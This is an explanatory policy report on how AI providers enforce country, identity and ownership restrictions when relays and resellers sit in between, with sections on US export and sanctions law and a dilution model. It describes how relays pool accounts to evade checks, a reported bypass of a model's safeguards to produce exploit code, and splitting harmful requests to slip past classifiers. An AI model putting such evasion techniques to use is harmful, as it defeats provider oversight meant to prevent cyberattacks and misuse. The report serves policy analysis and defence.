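# Enforcing Restrictions on Access to Frontier AI Models When Relays and Resellers Stand in Between

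## Access restrictions and the parties between provider and user

Frontier AI models, the most capable ones at any given time, mostly stay on computers that their developers control. A customer's software sends requests to the model over the internet through an application programming interface (API) and receives answers the same way. The company that runs the model and sells access to it is the provider. Every request has to reach machines the provider controls, so the provider can refuse some of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, refuse service in certain countries, ask some customers to prove who they are, and watch for prohibited uses. They do this to keep an advantage over rival states (above all China), to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, and to stop competitors from copying the models.

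Such rules are fairly simple to enforce when the provider's customer is also the end user, the person or organisation whose request the model answers. Often the customer is someone else. Software firms build products on models, cloud companies resell access to them, and where a provider refuses service, sellers forward requests through other people's accounts. An intermediary is any party that passes requests between the end user and the provider, with or without the provider's agreement.

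### One request by several routes

When a programmer buys access directly from the provider and asks a model to find a bug in some code, the request arrives with a credential, which is a key or login that proves which account is calling. The account includes a name, an email address, a payment card and perhaps a phone number. The provider also sees the text of the request and the network address of the machine that sent it. This information is useful but doesn't identify a person, because the provider knows only that somebody with the key sent that text from that machine.

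Many intermediaries are lawful and ordinary. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let a business use Claude to power products for its own users, so a programmer may be using a coding tool whose maker holds the account. The terms make the toolmaker responsible for everything done under its account and require it to cooperate when Anthropic asks to verify its identity and its use of the service. That clause does not require the toolmaker to identify the programmer. The terms also forbid resale without Anthropic's express approval. The distinction between building a product on Claude and reselling Claude is therefore important, but the two can look much alike to the provider because both can appear as one account sending many kinds of requests.

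Cloud platforms are the main kind of authorised reseller. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude to their own cloud customers. The cloud company opens the account, takes the payment and knows who the customer is, while the model's developer relies on the contract and on what the cloud company tells it. Anthropic's (2024) terms for Claude on Google's cloud allowed customers and their users to use it only in countries Anthropic supports. Customers agreed to this limit, but Google was better placed than Anthropic to notice if someone broke it.

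An aggregator is a lawful service that offers many providers' models through one interface and one bill. It adds a further step because the programmer has an account with the aggregator, which has its own account with the provider. The provider receives the text and the aggregator's credential, but not the programmer's card details or network address, which the aggregator can pass on if its contract requires it. An aggregator at least has a business to lose, so a provider that asks it about a suspicious request may get an answer.

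Relays are unauthorised services that forward many customers' requests through accounts they control. In China they are called "transfer stations", and according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a June 2026 WIRED story, they buy access to Anthropic's API abroad and redistribute it to users inside the country. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes their suppliers, which include farms that acquire accounts in bulk, platforms that lend out phone numbers for sign-up checks, and brokers who create false identities. The article summarises work by the think tank ChinaTalk that rests largely on interviews and circumstantial evidence, so the details are less certain than the basic arrangement. A relay serves its customers from a shared stock of accounts (account pooling), and the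 provider sees plausible account holders in permitted countries rather than the people using the model.

Sharing or stealing a credential requires no organisation. Several people may split a subscription, or a thief may copy a key that a company left exposed. The account holder is real, has passed whatever checks the provider makes, and may have been a good customer for years. The provider can observe a change in how the account is used if the change is large enough to stand out. Anthropic's terms require customers to report a compromised account promptly, but this helps only once the customer has noticed.

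In the last case, nobody has to hide anything. In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supply AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms that Washington accuses of ties to the Chinese military (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*). The sales were lawful because US export controls cover particular entities and places, and Singapore is not a restricted place (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*). The provider may know exactly which company holds the account, but it cannot see where the answers go afterwards or which part of the corporate group the subsidiary's staff are working for.

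### Three controls and what each takes for granted

A know-your-customer (KYC) check verifies a customer's identity before or during service, usually with an identity document, a company registration number, or both. The check works only if whoever passes it is, and remains, the user of the account. A relay can meet every requirement by paying a real person to complete the check.

A regional restriction refuses service by location, nationality or ownership. Providers cannot observe any of these directly, so they rely on information about the account or the machine. According to a note on Google's *Available regions* page, the restriction for users of Colab, a service that runs their code on Google's machines, depends on the region of the Colab machine, "not the region that the user is in". A copy of the page kept by Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows that the note was still in place in June 2026.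 Anthropic offers its Claude.ai chatbot only to customers "physically located" in a supported region, but it still has to infer their location from evidence about machines, cards and phones. When customers go through an intermediary in Singapore, that evidence points to Singapore for all of them, wherever they are.

Nationality is harder still to verify, even without an intermediary. On June 12, 2026, the US government placed export controls on two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to keep out foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", and it therefore suspended both models for every user. Since it could not verify the nationality of its direct customers, it was in no position to do so for people using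 the models through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 began to return to Anthropic's own services the next day, with access through the three clouds to follow separately.

In misuse monitoring, the provider inspects requests and account behaviour for prohibited use. Anthropic runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine an exchange as it happens and block the answer if the request looks dangerous. It also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards. When this analysis follows accounts, it assumes that each account's history belongs to one actor, so that a string of odd requests is meaningful and a ban removes the person responsible. Pooling breaks that assumption by mixing many people's requests in one account and spreading each person's requests across many accounts. A classifier that reads only the current exchange does not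 rely on account history, so it will block a request for attack code from a relay's customer as readily as from anyone else, and it can make the same mistakes.

### How the company rules tightened

The early rules were lists of countries, and geopolitics explains only part of them. When Anthropic widened access to Claude.ai in 2023, it named 95 countries, and VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries but still no Canada* noted that Canada was not among them. The lists have grown since, and today's gaps look more targeted. Neither OpenAI nor Google supports its API in mainland China, Hong Kong or Russia. OpenAI supports Afghanistan and Myanmar but not Venezuela, while Google supports Venezuela but not the other two. OpenAI also warns that account holders may lose their accounts for "offering access" from an unsupported place, so the rule covers resellers as well as users.

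Google's country list covers the Gemini API and AI Studio, a tool for developers, so it is not a complete list of where Gemini models are available. Google advises people outside the listed places to try the Gemini API on its cloud platform instead. This may explain why Hong Kong is missing from the list even though Google told the Financial Times that its AI products operate there, but neither the list nor the press accounts specify how the products are offered there.

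The companies enforce these lists with small checks that tie an account to a place. OpenAI verifies phone numbers by text message or, in the twelve countries listed in *Which countries do you support for WhatsApp phone verification?*, by WhatsApp. Anthropic told customers in 2025 that a card's billing address must match the card's country of origin and be in a supported billing location. These checks stop casual visitors from unsupported countries, but they also created the demand that phone-number platforms and account farms now meet.

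In April 2025 OpenAI added an identity check called "Verified Organization", according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). To use OpenAI's most advanced models, an organisation had to present a government ID from a supported country. Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models* reported that one ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. The current rule, in OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, is stricter. A person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. OpenAI may also ask for a selfie, and for businesses it may check registration or tax records and screen for risk. Because the rule limits how many accounts one willing person can verify, it is one of the few checks that, in effect, target pooling. However, it applies only to certain products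 and models, and a customer who fails keeps whatever access it already had.

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic extended its regional restriction to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever that organisation operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says the change was meant to close a gap, since Chinese companies were reaching Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* called it the first such change by a major US AI company. An ownership test like this directly covers the Singapore affiliate, but it depends on the provider finding out who owns a customer. It is ineffective against a relay, whose accounts may be registered to private individuals or to firms with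 no Chinese shareholders.

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a photo ID and a live selfie. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* quotes the company as saying that month that the checks were limited to "a few use cases". Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* adds that the policy covers free and paid consumer accounts and that a revised privacy policy formalised it from July 8. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* now also covers businesses, which must give a legal name, an address and a registration number. Photo IDs must be physical originals, not scans or digital IDs. Users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, during routine integrity checks, or for other safety and compliance reasons, so most may never be asked. According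 to *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, OpenAI also asks users for ID only occasionally, to confirm that they are eligible. Google's stated conditions for AI Studio are lighter: users must be in a supported region, be at least 18 and have a verified age on their Google account.

### A check borrowed from banks

Banks have long had to identify their customers, find out who really owns a client company, and report suspicious activity. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out the chips used to train new AI models, and credited Microsoft with an earlier call for something similar. They wanted the US government to make these providers identify any customer whose rented computing passed a threshold, set at first around the amount used to train models such as GPT-4.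 Only a handful of models would have qualified at the time. Providers bill for chips by the hour, so they already have the figures needed to calculate a customer's total, and orders of that size, worth tens of millions of dollars, normally go through a sales team. Providers would also record directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control a firm), ask what the computing was for, and look into any subletting.

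Egan and Heim also draw on banks' experience with evasion. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began splitting their money into smaller sums, a practice known as structuring, and shell companies were used to hide the real owners. Egan and Heim expect customers who rent chips to use both methods, and propose that cloud companies share information to catch those who spread one project over several providers. The paper leaves aside inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests and is all that API customers buy.

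The scheme does not carry over easily to those customers, mainly because their requests are easy to split. A developer training a large model wants thousands of chips wired closely together, and loses much of the benefit by scattering the job. Requests to a finished model can be spread across a thousand accounts without lowering the quality of the answers. Egan and Heim could also expect most renters to fall far below the threshold or well above it, with few in between. Model access has no such gap, since a dangerous request can be a single message from a free account. However, the model provider has one advantage over a chip rental company bound by confidentiality, which sees only hours and chip types. The model provider can examine the text of every request, including those that come through a relay.

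### What the restrictions are for

In a September 2025 statement, Anthropic gave several reasons for restricting access by firms under Chinese control. It argued that these firms can be compelled to share data or help intelligence services, and that they could build applications that end up serving the military, distil Claude (train their own models on its outputs), or use it to compete with American and allied companies. Anthropic's commercial terms separately forbid customers everywhere from using Claude to train competing models. The classifiers on Fable 5 have a different purpose, which is to keep people of any nationality from using it for cyberattacks.

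A control can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. A classifier can stop a dangerous request however many intermediaries it has passed through, but it won't block a barred firm's engineer who wants help with an ordinary billing program, and a national advantage in software consists mostly of ordinary programs. Country lists don't stop a criminal in a supported country, but they make access less reliable and more difficult for programmers in China. This has some value even when many get through, because national advantage is a matter of degree, whereas with the worst kinds of misuse a single success may be enough to cause the harm.

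Distillation is an intermediate case. It requires a large volume of answers, so a provider can slow it by limiting volume, without knowing who is asking. People disagree about whether restricting it is worth the effort. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that when Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories in February 2026 of distilling Claude, some critics called the complaint hypocritical because AI developers train so freely on copyrighted work, and others saw a company seeking rules that would hamper its rivals.

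How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat Chinese-owned affiliates depends on which purpose they put first. The fullest account of their positions is a Ukrainian summary of the Financial Times story, InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). OpenAI accepts Chinese-owned customers in places where it can monitor compliance and detect distillation, and in June 2026 it cut off API users linked to Alibaba whom it suspected of distillation. Google sells in Singapore and Hong Kong under terms that forbid distillation, and acknowledges that restrictions based on geography alone are easy to evade. Both policies protect the models from copying but let subsidiaries of Chinese companies benefit from ordinary use. Anthropic's ownership test is meant to deny them that benefit too. Anthropic concedes that the test is hard to enforce, and in early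 July 2026 it was only starting to close the routes users took around it.

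## What the law requires of providers and resellers

The country lists, identity checks and ownership test that keep most people in China off Claude and ChatGPT are company policy. As of December 2026, no general US rule forbids an American company to answer a question from an ordinary programmer in Shanghai. People who describe a US government ban on Chinese users, or relays that sell "illegally", tend to confuse a provider's contract with the law. A customer who breaks the contract can lose the account and might be sued. Anyone who violates export controls or sanctions can be fined and imprisoned, and these rules also bind people who never agreed to them, including resellers.

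The law covers the chips that models run on, dealings with sanctioned parties and, arguably, some of the models' answers. For eighteen days in June 2026, it also covered access to two models.

### When remote use counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can require a licence for an export. Sending controlled goods, software or technical information out of the United States is an export. A company also makes an export, called a "deemed export", when it gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The export is treated as going to that person's country. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

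BIS has long treated remote use differently from exports. In January 2009 it advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It took a similar view of software on a US server, which foreigners could use remotely as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) lists three such opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which industry has widely relied on. On this view, an engineer in Shanghai may use a program that runs in Virginia, even if emailing the same program to Shanghai would need a licence.

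A chatbot user sends a prompt and gets back text, but never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) argues that calling this a "release" of the model's technology is a considerable stretch, since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not release it. The government's best reply is that distillation, which trains another model on the chatbot's outputs, might slowly transfer the model. The essay answers that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a patient engineer can work back from it to something like the source, so the possibility of distillation shouldn't make chatbot access a release either. This seems right as a reading of the existing rules, though it is no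 argument against Congress or BIS writing a different rule for models.

Whether export controls cover a model's answers is a harder question. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that an export control might cover: the weights, particular outputs, and any use of the running model. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and an answer could contain such information. According to a Just Security article on model outputs, frontier models can probably already generate information that US rules control, including technical data about weapons. The article adds that the rules suit single transfers between known parties, whereas a model produces new text on demand for people who may be anonymous. If a model gave controlled information to an account in Singapore and a relay passed it on to Shenzhen,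 the relay might itself be reexporting that information. However, this theory covers only dangerous technical answers, so it gives the government no basis for stopping a model from helping with a billing program.

### A control on weights that never took effect

The United States once wrote a control on models into its regulations. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes as setting new controls on both advanced chips and model weights. The entry for weights, Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

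The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The rule stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, although some accounts date its repeal to the announcement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed most of the rule, including ECCN 4E091, on November 19, 2026.

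Even in full force, 4E091 would have done little about relays. As Rozenshtein points out, the weights of a model served through an API never leave the provider's servers, so a control on weights does not reach ordinary users. It would not have covered a person in China using Claude through somebody else's account. It would have applied to a company that copied its model to a data centre abroad, to someone who stole the weights, and to foreign employees who handle them.

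### The Fable directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could have access to either model. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were needed.

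According to Anthropic, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested less capable models and found that they could produce the same results. The government saw a greater danger, and in Rozenshtein's account, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, described the bypass as enabling a working cyber weapon.

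The letter was an "is informed" notice, which BIS uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had used such notices fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. It adds that no export control applied to access to the Anthropic models before June 12. Because the notices are private, outsiders cannot rule out that other companies have received them.

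Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both are a poor fit for the order. The military-intelligence provision concerns named countries, but the order also covered Canadians. Mayer Brown considers a worldwide requirement on those grounds unprecedented, and says the same of BIS treating access through an API as an export. Export control experts told the Miami Herald that the regulations do not control remote access. Rozenshtein finds the framework plausible on its face but doubts that it supports a ban on all foreign use.

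Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not comply by checking users' locations, because a French citizen in Chicago and an American next door can produce identical records. Blocking only people who appeared to be abroad would have left foreign nationals in the United States with access, in breach of the order, so Anthropic blocked everyone.

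Business accounts made the order harder to comply with. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority. To keep such a customer, Anthropic would have needed the company to check each employee's nationality and separate access accordingly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls on users' nationality.

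When the government first relaxed the order, it stopped trying to sort individuals. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how the exemption extended to those organisations' foreign employees and to Anthropic's own. Anthropic then had to recognise a few organisations on a list, which it could do, and the organisations answered for their staff. This works for a small number of closely managed customers. It would be much harder with the hundreds of millions of people to whom, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had made Fable available.

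Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, citing BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks they then posed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes the announcement, which ended the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it still had not found a better way to establish its users' nationality.

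The withdrawal left the legal question open. Members of Congress had asked about it in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), which called the action an apparently significant new use of export control powers. At a House hearing in July, BIS Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that BIS's letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now knew that if they did not follow the path in the president's June executive order, BIS had tools to limit the spread of models. The order asks developers to share frontier models with the government before release, but compliance is formally voluntary.

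### The November rule on remote access to chips

For chips, BIS has since found a way to restrict remote use without deciding whether remote use is an export. Chinese companies that cannot buy the best American chips have been able to rent them in other countries. The think tank IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* (2026) estimates that if reports of the amounts are right, renting could raise China's access to advanced computing by about 60%. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its new rule is meant to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipment. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for artificial intelligence.)

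The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule in force since November 19, requires a licence from anyone who exports advanced chips, or moves them within or between foreign countries, with "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in such a place. It therefore treats a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore like its parent in Beijing.

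The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2023, rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster explains that operators must add up the computing power in data centres that are linked to share work, so they cannot get under the threshold by splitting a customer between two connected buildings.

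The rule also covers later changes in use. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive, the operator may need a licence even though it took no part in the original export. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain one or face future export restrictions. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres have a legal duty, beyond any promise to a supplier, to carry out "robust" due diligence on their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the countries concerned.

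BIS also added a licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can avoid that requirement by meeting reporting conditions.

*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the rule closes a loophole in the restrictions on chips. The rule does much less to restrict access to models. When Claude answers a request from Shenzhen on chips in Virginia, no chips are exported or transferred within a foreign country, so the rule does not cover the request. If the provider uses a data centre abroad, whether the rule applies depends on what counts as giving a company "direct or indirect access" to computing power. A company that rents servers clearly has that access, since it decides what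 they run. This is less clear for a company that buys answers, since it receives the output of computing it does not direct.

The narrower reading, which leaves out customers who only query a model, fits the text better. BIS says it is concerned about companies using this much computing power to train and run advanced models of their own. The threshold also measures chip capacity, which is easier to apply to a customer renting whole racks than to one whose request occupies part of a chip for a few seconds. Still, the rule covers computing provided "to or for" a company, and BIS thought it necessary to exempt commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, which suggests that it is concerned with more than training. A cautious provider might therefore count its Chinese corporate customers at an overseas site, although one programmer asking for help with code is far below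 the threshold.

### Customer checks for cloud companies

In January 2024 BIS proposed a more direct duty to identify customers. US companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have had to run written customer identification programmes, collecting foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and network addresses, and verifying who the customers were. They would also have had to report certain foreign customers training large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

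Foreign resellers were central to the plan. A US cloud company would have had to ensure that each of its foreign resellers also ran an identification programme, and to give Commerce a copy of that programme on request. If a reseller failed to fix defects in its programme, the cloud company would have had to end the relationship. This would have extended the duty to the businesses that deal directly with customers, and given the US company a strong reason to check their compliance.

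The proposal has not become law. BIS stopped taking public comments in April 2024 and had issued no final version by the end of 2025. The requirement to report AI training has also lost its legal basis, because Donald Trump revoked the Biden order behind it in January 2025. The identity checks rest on a different order, which Trump signed in January 2021.

Even if the proposed rule had been finalized, it would probably not have covered most customers of AI models. The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. Someone who calls Claude through an API does not run their own software on the provider's machines. Reselling model access would therefore not, by itself, have required an aggregator to identify its users.

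BIS has imposed customer checks as a licence condition in one narrower setting, which also concerns chips. Under a rule in the January 15 Federal Register (2026), an exporter seeking a licence to send certain chips to China must show that the recipient will use rigorous KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explicit power over remote access to controlled items. The bill was still pending at the end of June. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) reads the House text as covering software that customers use over the internet, which would give BIS clear authority to control access to American models. The Senate version covers only rented infrastructure. IAPS wants to extend it to managed services on which customers train or run models, but warns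 that an even wider definition could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software. It also sees a case for including models, because Congress could then limit the power used in the Fable directive, which rests on provisions written for other purposes.

Passing either version of the bill would not by itself bar anyone in China from using Claude, because BIS would still have to write the control. As Mayer Brown observes, the bill's existence also implies that BIS needs authority beyond what present law gives it to control remote access.

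### Sanctions and ownership

Treasury sanctions apply more directly, because they cover services as well as exports. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs them, forbids Americans to deal with "blocked" persons, whose property US law freezes. It also enforces broad embargoes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for some communications. The sanctions on Russia cover certain cloud-based services. An American provider has a legal problem if a blocked company opens an account with it, whether or not the model's answers count as exports.

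One possible defence is an exemption in the main sanctions statute, which does not allow controls on "informational materials". The Harvard Law Review essay notes that Fable and its outputs might qualify. But the exemption has traditionally protected material that already exists, such as books and films. A model writes its answer after the customer asks, so the defence is doubtful for a paid service.

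Ownership matters because a barred company can act through subsidiaries. Under OFAC's 50 percent rule, a company is blocked if blocked persons together own half or more of it, directly or through other firms. Two blocked owners with 25% each are enough. Control alone does not trigger the rule, even if a blocked person runs the company and holds 49% of its shares.

Until September 2025, when the Commerce Department put a company on the Entity List, its main export blacklist, the restrictions did not automatically apply to the company's legally separate subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule then extended those restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule for one year on November 10, 2025, after a trade truce with China.

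| Test | Which companies it covers | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, November 2026 chip rule | Headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or an arms-embargoed country | Advanced chips for data centres that serve these companies above the threshold | In force since November 19, 2026 |
| Commerce, Affiliates Rule | Listed parties own 50% or more | Items under the export regulations | Suspended until November 9, 2026; applies again after that date unless Commerce extended the pause |
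| Treasury, 50 percent rule | Blocked persons own 50% or more | Nearly all dealings, including services | In force |

None of these tests makes it unlawful to sell ordinary model access to a company just because it is Chinese. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, but being on that list does not trigger either of the 50 percent tests. The Affiliates Rule matters less for models than its breadth suggests, because it restricts items under the export regulations, and BIS has traditionally treated remote use as outside those regulations. Anthropic's ownership test goes further than the law, because it applies whether or not a company or its owners are on any list.

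### Liability with and without knowledge

Civil liability under OFAC's rules is strict, so a company can owe a penalty for serving a blocked person even if it neither knew nor had reason to know who the customer was. OFAC considers the company's precautions when deciding whether to impose a penalty and how large it should be. Criminal liability requires a wilful violation.

Under export law, a company can face a civil penalty, without proof of knowledge, for shipping an item without a licence that the destination requires. But many controls on how a buyer will use an item, including the new one on data centres, apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of that use. The regulations define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability, and BIS can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS can remove doubt about whether a company needs a licence by sending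 it an "is informed" letter, which imposes the requirement directly.

Whether liability is strict or requires knowledge makes a large difference when an intermediary is present. Suppose a blocked firm reaches an American model through a relay that uses accounts in the names of private individuals. Under strict liability, the provider bears some of the risk and so has a reason to check who is behind its accounts, even though it may not be able to find out much. Where liability requires knowledge, a provider deceived by the relay has a good defence, so the disguise protects the provider as well as the blocked firm. That defence weakens as warning signs accumulate. For example, a data centre operator whose Singapore tenant has no visible business and pays from a bank in Shenzhen can hardly claim later that it suspected nothing.

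Strict liability has drawbacks too. A provider that cannot tell risky customers from harmless ones may refuse to serve whole countries to be safe, much as Anthropic shut out everyone in June.

### Whether relays break the law

A relay that resells Claude without permission breaks Anthropic's terms. In the United States that is mainly a contract matter, but some ways of doing it can be crimes. Using stolen keys may violate computer misuse law, and opening accounts with forged documents may be fraud. Serving a blocked person would also raise a sanctions problem. A relay is harder to prosecute if it uses real accounts with their owners' consent and serves ordinary programmers.

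China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Services capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. If a service supplied from abroad does not comply, the internet regulator can have it blocked. A relay that openly sells an unregistered foreign chatbot to the mainland public therefore risks breaking Chinese law, regardless of whether the chatbot's maker or the US government allows the sale. The measures do not apply to organisations that use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a company using Claude internally is exempt even if the relay that supplies it is not.

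## Why each control weakens when an intermediary is added: a model with numbers

US law leaves most ordinary access to company policy, so a relay's main obstacle is the provider. A relay changes who appears to be asking but usually passes on the question unchanged, so checks based on the question should remain much more effective than checks based on the account. Simple arithmetic gives a rough sense of how much the account-based checks weaken. The user numbers, prices and detection rates are illustrative values chosen for easy sums, not measurements from any provider.

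### What the provider still controls

A relay that sells real Claude has to send each request to the provider, which runs the model and can refuse to answer. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes resellers in Beijing who do this through accounts registered abroad. Qian writes in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* that American providers "do not control inference" for people who use a transfer station, and that the relay's operator does, but this is wrong if taken literally.

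Some checks are available only to whoever runs the model. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tested a small classifier, called a probe, that reads the numbers Claude Sonnet 4 computes internally as it processes an exchange. They set it to refuse only 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies a two-stage version for Google's Gemini, in which a probe that uses little compute runs first and a language model that uses more compute then checks some of the traffic. A relay has no access to these internal numbers and cannot switch the probe off.

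Safeguards on the model have worked at least once against a customer the provider had barred. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese laboratory Zhipu tried to distil Claude Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded the attempts. Its staff then continued the distillation on an older Claude model and another American company's model, which they judged less well protected.

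Qian's claim is better read as a claim about delivery. The relay decides which requests to forward, which model to send them to, and what the customer gets back. If it secretly answers a request with a cheaper model, the provider doesn't see the request, but the customer gets no help from the provider's model. The relay can also keep every answer and resell it.

Content checks have a limit that has nothing to do with relays, which is that the harm must be visible in the exchange. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that a distillation query looks the same to the API as a legitimate one. Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people. The instructions read like an ordinary role-play product, and nothing inside a single exchange revealed the fraud. A person can also split a dangerous project into harmless-looking questions. Brown, Sabbaghi and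 colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, gave such fragments to Llama Guard, a publicly available safety classifier, and it scored 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one.)

For cases like these, the provider needs to know what else the same person has asked, and a relay hides that. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards lists real-time classifiers separately from offline monitoring and access controls. The distinction is useful here because a relay leaves the classifiers largely intact but weakens most of the other controls, which depend on each account belonging to one person.

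A lawful intermediary may still know which user made each request, even when the provider does not. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming tool, describes gateways that a company can put between its developers and the provider. Such a gateway holds the provider's key, gives each developer a separate login and records each developer's usage. A relay may hold similar records because it has to bill its customers, but it has strong reasons to keep them from the provider.

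### Dilution

For illustration, suppose a classifier flags requests that look suspicious but aren't bad enough to block. It flags 0.5% of an ordinary user's requests and 20% of one bad user's. If the bad user has their own account, that account's flag rate is 40 times the ordinary rate.

Now let 50 people share the account equally, one of them the bad user. The account's flag rate is the average over everyone in it. Write *q* for the bad user's rate, *b* for everyone else's and *n* for the number of users:

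account rate = (*q* + (*n* − 1)*b*) / *n* = *b* + (*q* − *b*) / *n*

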